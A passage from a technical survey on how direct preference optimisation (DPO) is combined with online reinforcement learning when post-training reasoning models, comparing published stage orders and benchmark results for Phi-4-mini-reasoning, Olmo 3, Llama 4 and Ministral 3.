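Yuan and colleagues taught their string functions by putting each function's definition in the prompt, collecting the model's correct solutions, and removing the definition before SFT. The model thus learned from solutions that it wrote itself but could not have found without the definitions. A researcher could make DPO pairs in the same way, by giving the model a hint or the outline of a human proof while it samples the correct solutions.

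### Adding exploration on purpose

Researchers can also make the model's own samples more varied, most simply by raising the temperature. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% and a rare one 0.1%, the first is 900 times as likely as the second at temperature 1 and about 190 times as likely at 1.3. However, a higher temperature also makes every other unlikely token more common throughout the solution, including mistakes. Drawing more samples avoids this problem but takes more compute. When Yue and colleagues increased GRPO's group size from 8 to 32, the trained model's pass@128 improved but remained below the base model's.

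Both methods work equally well for building a fixed dataset. An exploration bonus, by contrast, changes what the model tries next, so it needs online or semi-online training. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), a method from 2024, adds one to online DPO:

loss = DPO loss + α × log π(response from the reference model)

Minimising the added term shifts probability from the reference model's typical responses to unusual ones. DPO then reinforces the unusual responses that turn out well. Any that turn out badly become the rejected halves of new pairs, so DPO makes them less likely again.

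The size of α matters because the bonus does not fade as the margin grows. With beta at 0.1, DPO's push on each response in a pair starts with a weight of 0.05. An α of 0.005 would add a push a tenth as strong. But at a margin of 4, DPO's weight has fallen to about 0.0018, so the bonus is stronger. Without a steady supply of new pairs, the bonus would keep moving the model away from its usual solutions, including good ones.

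In mathematics, most unusual solutions are wrong, and the bonus does not distinguish the promising ones from the rest. Suppose it makes each of the two rare steps in the thought experiment five times as likely. Their combination becomes 25 times as likely, or one in 40,000, so the chance of finding it in 1,600 samples rises from 0.16% to about 4%. Adding easier problems that reward the first step by itself could raise that chance to 55%.

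## How released models combine DPO with online training

Most of the experiments described so far compare one training method with another, but developers of released models usually run several in sequence. DPO can come before online training, follow it or replace it. Lambert describes DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers within many rounds of training.

Developers often publish scores after each training stage, but the gain from a stage reflects its new data, additional compute and different starting model as well as its loss function. To isolate a stage's effect, a developer has to leave it out and keep the rest the same. Of the developers discussed below, only the Olmo 3 team published such a test for DPO.

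### The order of the stages

According to the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Meta trained Llama 3 (July 2024) in six rounds. In each round, Meta trained a reward model, used it to select the best of several sampled responses, and applied SFT and then DPO. This was iterated DPO with very few refreshes of the preference pairs, and no online training followed. Tülu 3 (November 2024) used SFT, then DPO, then online training with answer checkers.

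Later developers have used DPO either before or after online training. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describe models trained with DPO first, while *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) and *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) put it last.

| | Stages | DPO pairs | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Two stages of imitation, DPO, online training | Correct and incorrect solutions, mostly by DeepSeek-R1 | Not published |
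| Olmo 3 Think | SFT, DPO, online training | Responses by a strong model and a weak one | Up to 200,000 |
| Llama 4 | SFT, online training, DPO | Not published | Not published |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | SFT, GRPO, online DPO | Two responses by the current model, ranked by a reward model | Not published |

Of the four reports, only the one on Phi-4-mini-reasoning describes pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones, and another model generated most of those solutions. None of the four describes fixed pairs sampled from the starting model and labelled by an answer checker, although many of the experiments above used such pairs.

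### Phi-4-mini-reasoning: a use for discarded solutions

To train Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which has 3.8 billion parameters, Xu, Peng and colleagues collected about 10 million solutions to 1.6 million problems from public datasets and from DeepSeek-R1. They first trained the model to imitate the correct solutions, then to imitate a smaller and harder selection of them. For DPO, they paired the incorrect solutions, which they had not yet used, with correct ones.

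The developers used GPT-4o-mini to recheck the solutions that the answer checker had marked as incorrect, because DPO would have trained the model against any correct solution wrongly marked that way. They kept only problems of at least high-school level and made one training pass through the pairs.

The table gives accuracy after each stage, averaged over three runs. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

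| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 71.8% | 36.9% |
| First imitation stage | 30.0% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| Second imitation stage | 43.3% | 89.3% | 48.3% |
| DPO | 50.0% | 93.6% | 49.0% |
| Online training | 57.5% | 94.6% | 52.0% |

DPO came first and added 4.3 points on MATH-500, reducing the share of problems the model got wrong from 10.7% to 6.4%. Online training then added one point, but it had fewer errors left to correct. On AIME, DPO's gain equals two problems. Xu, Peng and colleagues published no scores for online training without the DPO stage, so these figures do not show whether DPO improved the final model.

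They also credit DPO with raising pass@k on AIME 2024. However, they compared the DPO model with the original model, so the two imitation stages may account for most of the increase. Online training then added about seven points on average, whereas in Yue and colleagues' experiments it usually lowered pass@k for large k.

The online stage balanced correct and incorrect solutions, as preference pairs do. On hard problems, the developers sometimes needed 128 samples to get a single correct solution. They kept all the correct solutions and an equal number of randomly chosen incorrect ones. If four of 128 solutions are correct, the original GRPO formula gives each correct solution a score of about 5.6 and each incorrect one about −0.18. Calculating the scores after rebalancing changes them to +1 and −1. This makes training more stable but, like DPO, discards the information about how rare correct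 solutions were.

### Olmo 3: the same model with and without DPO

Olmo 3 is a family of open models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. The Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly.

Ettinger and colleagues trained the Think models with SFT on about 2.3 million examples, then turned to DPO after more SFT stopped helping. Further SFT on responses by Qwen3-32B lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter development version from 70.3% to 64.5%, and scores fell on all ten tests. The team then used the same responses as the chosen answers in preference pairs, with responses by the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected answers. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 72.9%.

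Ettinger and colleagues relied on the gap in ability between the two Qwen models, which averaged 83.2% and 35.1% on the same tests, instead of using an answer checker to sort the pairs. Lee and colleagues' results with s1-7B and s1-3B support this approach. Only about a tenth of the 200,000 prompts came from maths datasets, so the gains on AIME did not depend on a large collection of maths pairs.

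To test the DPO stage, the developers ran 1,000 updates of online training on the 7-billion-parameter model, once from the SFT version and once from the DPO version:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6% | 57.6% | 67.8% | 77.9% | 70.1% |
| SFT, DPO | 74.6% | 62.7% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 72.7% |
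| SFT, online training | 70.0% | 62.4% | 70.7% | 82.8% | 71.9% |
| SFT, DPO, online training | 73.2% | 64.2% | 73.4% | 82.3% | 74.1% |

The DPO stage improved the final average by 2.2 points. This gain is unlikely to be evaluation noise, because Ettinger and colleagues' figures for repeated evaluations imply a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points for this average. But they trained each version once, and another training run might have given a different gap.

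The two stages seem to improve partly different skills. DPO alone added 2.6 points to the SFT model and online training alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, almost the sum of the two. DPO alone helped more than online training alone with programming and AIME 2024, while online training alone helped with following instructions, which DPO alone made slightly worse.

Ettinger and colleagues write that online training improves a model more after DPO than directly after SFT. By these averages, it added less after DPO, 1.4 points instead of 1.8, but the final model was better because it started from a higher score.

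This test is the best evidence in these reports that a DPO stage can improve a model that later receives online training, but it does not compare DPO with online training on equal terms. The DPO stage used responses from a stronger model, which the SFT version never received during online training, and the version with DPO had more training in total. The developers also selected the online training problems separately for each starting point, although the SFT version performed similarly with either set.

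A longer online run might have narrowed the gap. During the 1,000 updates, the version without DPO came close to the version with it on AIME 2025 and matched it on OMEGA, a set of maths problems, but never overtook it. When the developers continued online training of the 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 to 2,300 updates, its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5% to 78.1% and had not levelled off. They did not run this longer training from an SFT model.

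DPO takes little compute, which strengthens the case for including it. For the larger model, the developers tried several learning rates in about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run, so a single run took at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. The initial online run took about five days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 27,000 GPU-hours, and the continuation took another 113,000. The DPO figure excludes the compute used to generate the responses with the two Qwen models.

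### The same stage from different starting points

The four Olmo 3 models show how much a stage's gain depends on the model that enters it. These are their scores on AIME 2025:

| | After SFT | After DPO | After online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, 7 billion | 57.6% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| Think, 32 billion | 66.2% | 70.7% | 72.5% |
| Instruct, 7 billion | 7.2% | 20.4% | 32.5% |
| Instruct, 32 billion | 8.2% | 23.3% | 57.9% |

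DPO added about five points to the Think models and 13 to 15 to the Instruct models. Online training added about two points to the Think models but almost 35 to the larger Instruct model, so which method added more depended on the model. The training data also differed, since the Instruct pairs included conversations with several turns and responses ranked by a language model.

DPO can also lower a benchmark score. The smaller Think model's MATH score fell from 94.4% to 92.4% after DPO, then rose to 95.1% after online training.

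### More reliable answers or more problems solved

Olmo 3 provides some evidence on whether DPO narrows the range of problems a model can solve with many attempts. DPO reduced the model's entropy but increased its pass@k on AIME at every k shown, up to 32. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that DPO extended what the model could do, rather than only making solutions it could already find more likely. But 32 attempts are too few to detect most of the rare solutions that Yue and colleagues found with up to 1,024. The chosen responses also came from a stronger model, so DPO on a model's own solutions might not have the same effect.

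*Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares SFT and DPO on formal reasoning that a program can check. DPO improved average accuracy and consistency for all three model sizes. But it enabled the models to solve few new problems:

| | Solved only after DPO | Solved only after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 25 | 8 |
| 9 billion parameters | 13 | 8 |
| 27 billion parameters | 7 | 0 |

Both versions of the smallest model solved 7,213 problems at least once, so the 25 extra problems are a very small addition. Here, DPO mainly made the model more reliable, much as online training often does.

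### Llama 4: DPO after exploration

Meta changed its training sequence for Llama 4 to light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. It had found that SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model", which restricted exploration during online training and reduced accuracy, especially in reasoning, programming and mathematics.

This is plausible because training that strengthens one approach can make a rarer approach too unlikely for online training to sample, as in the earlier thought experiment about rare steps.

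Meta used other Llama models to identify easy examples in its SFT data and removed them, which cut the data by more than half. For Behemoth, a much larger model in the same family, it removed 95%. During online training, Meta repeatedly used the current model to select problems of medium or high difficulty. It applied DPO at the end to fix remaining flaws in response quality.

DPO before online training does not always do harm. Olmo 3's DPO stage reduced entropy, as Meta's account would suggest, but the final model was better with DPO than without it. The amount of training may explain the difference, since Olmo 3 had one pass of DPO with an early stop, whereas Llama 3 had gone through six rounds of SFT and DPO.

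Meta's account is weaker evidence than the Olmo 3 test because Meta did not publish scores with and without the earlier DPO stage. Meta also discusses SFT and DPO together and changed both the data and the order of the training stages, so the improvement could have come from removing easy SFT examples.

Applying DPO last may also preserve its improvements to chat, which later training can undo. After DPO, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model won 78.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, up from 69.1% after SFT. Online training reduced this to 74.2%, and the longer run brought it back to 69.1%.

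### Ministral 3: online DPO to improve conversation

Liu and colleagues used DPO to improve conversation in the reasoning versions of Ministral 3, a family of models from the French company Mistral with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. After SFT, the developers trained the reasoning models with GRPO, first on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning and then on more general tasks. The resulting models reasoned well but were weaker at conversation, so the developers added a stage of online DPO.

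For each prompt, the current model generated two responses at a temperature of 0.7, and a reward model estimated the probability that each was better. The loss used these probabilities, whereas DPO treats one response as the certain winner. The developers also rescaled the loss to make it less sensitive to beta. A response that repeated itself endlessly lost automatically. Because the responses were newly sampled, the developers could train against this fault even if it might not appear in a fixed dataset.

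The developers removed the reasoning and had the reward model score only the final response, so the labels did not depend directly on whether the reasoning was sound. This use of DPO is very different from training on correct and incorrect solutions, even though the loss is similar.

Online DPO clearly improved the chat scores of the two larger models. The smallest model showed no significant improvement on public tests but did better in Mistral's own human evaluations, so Mistral released the version with DPO. Liu and colleagues did not publish maths scores from before and after this stage. Those scores would have been useful for checking whether maths accuracy fell, since online training on chat lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 12 points in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments.

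The Ministral models without long reasoning went straight from SFT to online DPO. Liu and colleagues found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO for these models, which agrees with the controlled chat experiments described earlier, but they give no figures for the comparison.

### Shortening solutions

DPO can also make a model more concise. An answer checker cannot rank two correct solutions, but a developer can prefer the shorter one. The Chinese company Moonshot did this for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. In each pair, Moonshot chose the shortest correct solution and rejected a longer one, which was sometimes also correct.

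Pairs that favour shorter solutions counter the tendency to write longer ones, which rewards for correctness do not control. PCL-Reasoner-V1.5, for example, wrote much longer solutions after offline training. But some problems require long solutions, so the preference for brevity needs limits. If almost every chosen solution is shorter than the rejected one, the model can reduce the DPO loss by learning to stop early, even when it has not finished reasoning.

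Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the lengths of responses in the DPO data for Olmo 3 Instruct to encourage concise answers. Online training then improved the models further while keeping their answers short. During the DPO stage, the smaller model's accuracy on MATH rose from 65.1% to 79.6%, so a model can learn to prefer shorter answers and still improve at mathematics. The increase does not show what the length adjustment contributed, because the pairs also differed in quality.

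### Strong models without DPO

Developers can also train strong reasoning models without DPO. DeepSeek alternated SFT with GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1, and used GRPO without any SFT for an experimental version described in the first section. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning-plus with SFT, then with GRPO on mathematics alone. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), the GRPO stage used only 6,400 problems and significantly improved accuracy in mathematics and reasoning.

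Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning-plus without DPO, although it had already used DPO on pivotal tokens for Phi-4 and also used it for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, published the same month. This choice is not evidence against DPO, because Microsoft did not report training Phi-4-reasoning-plus with an additional DPO stage.
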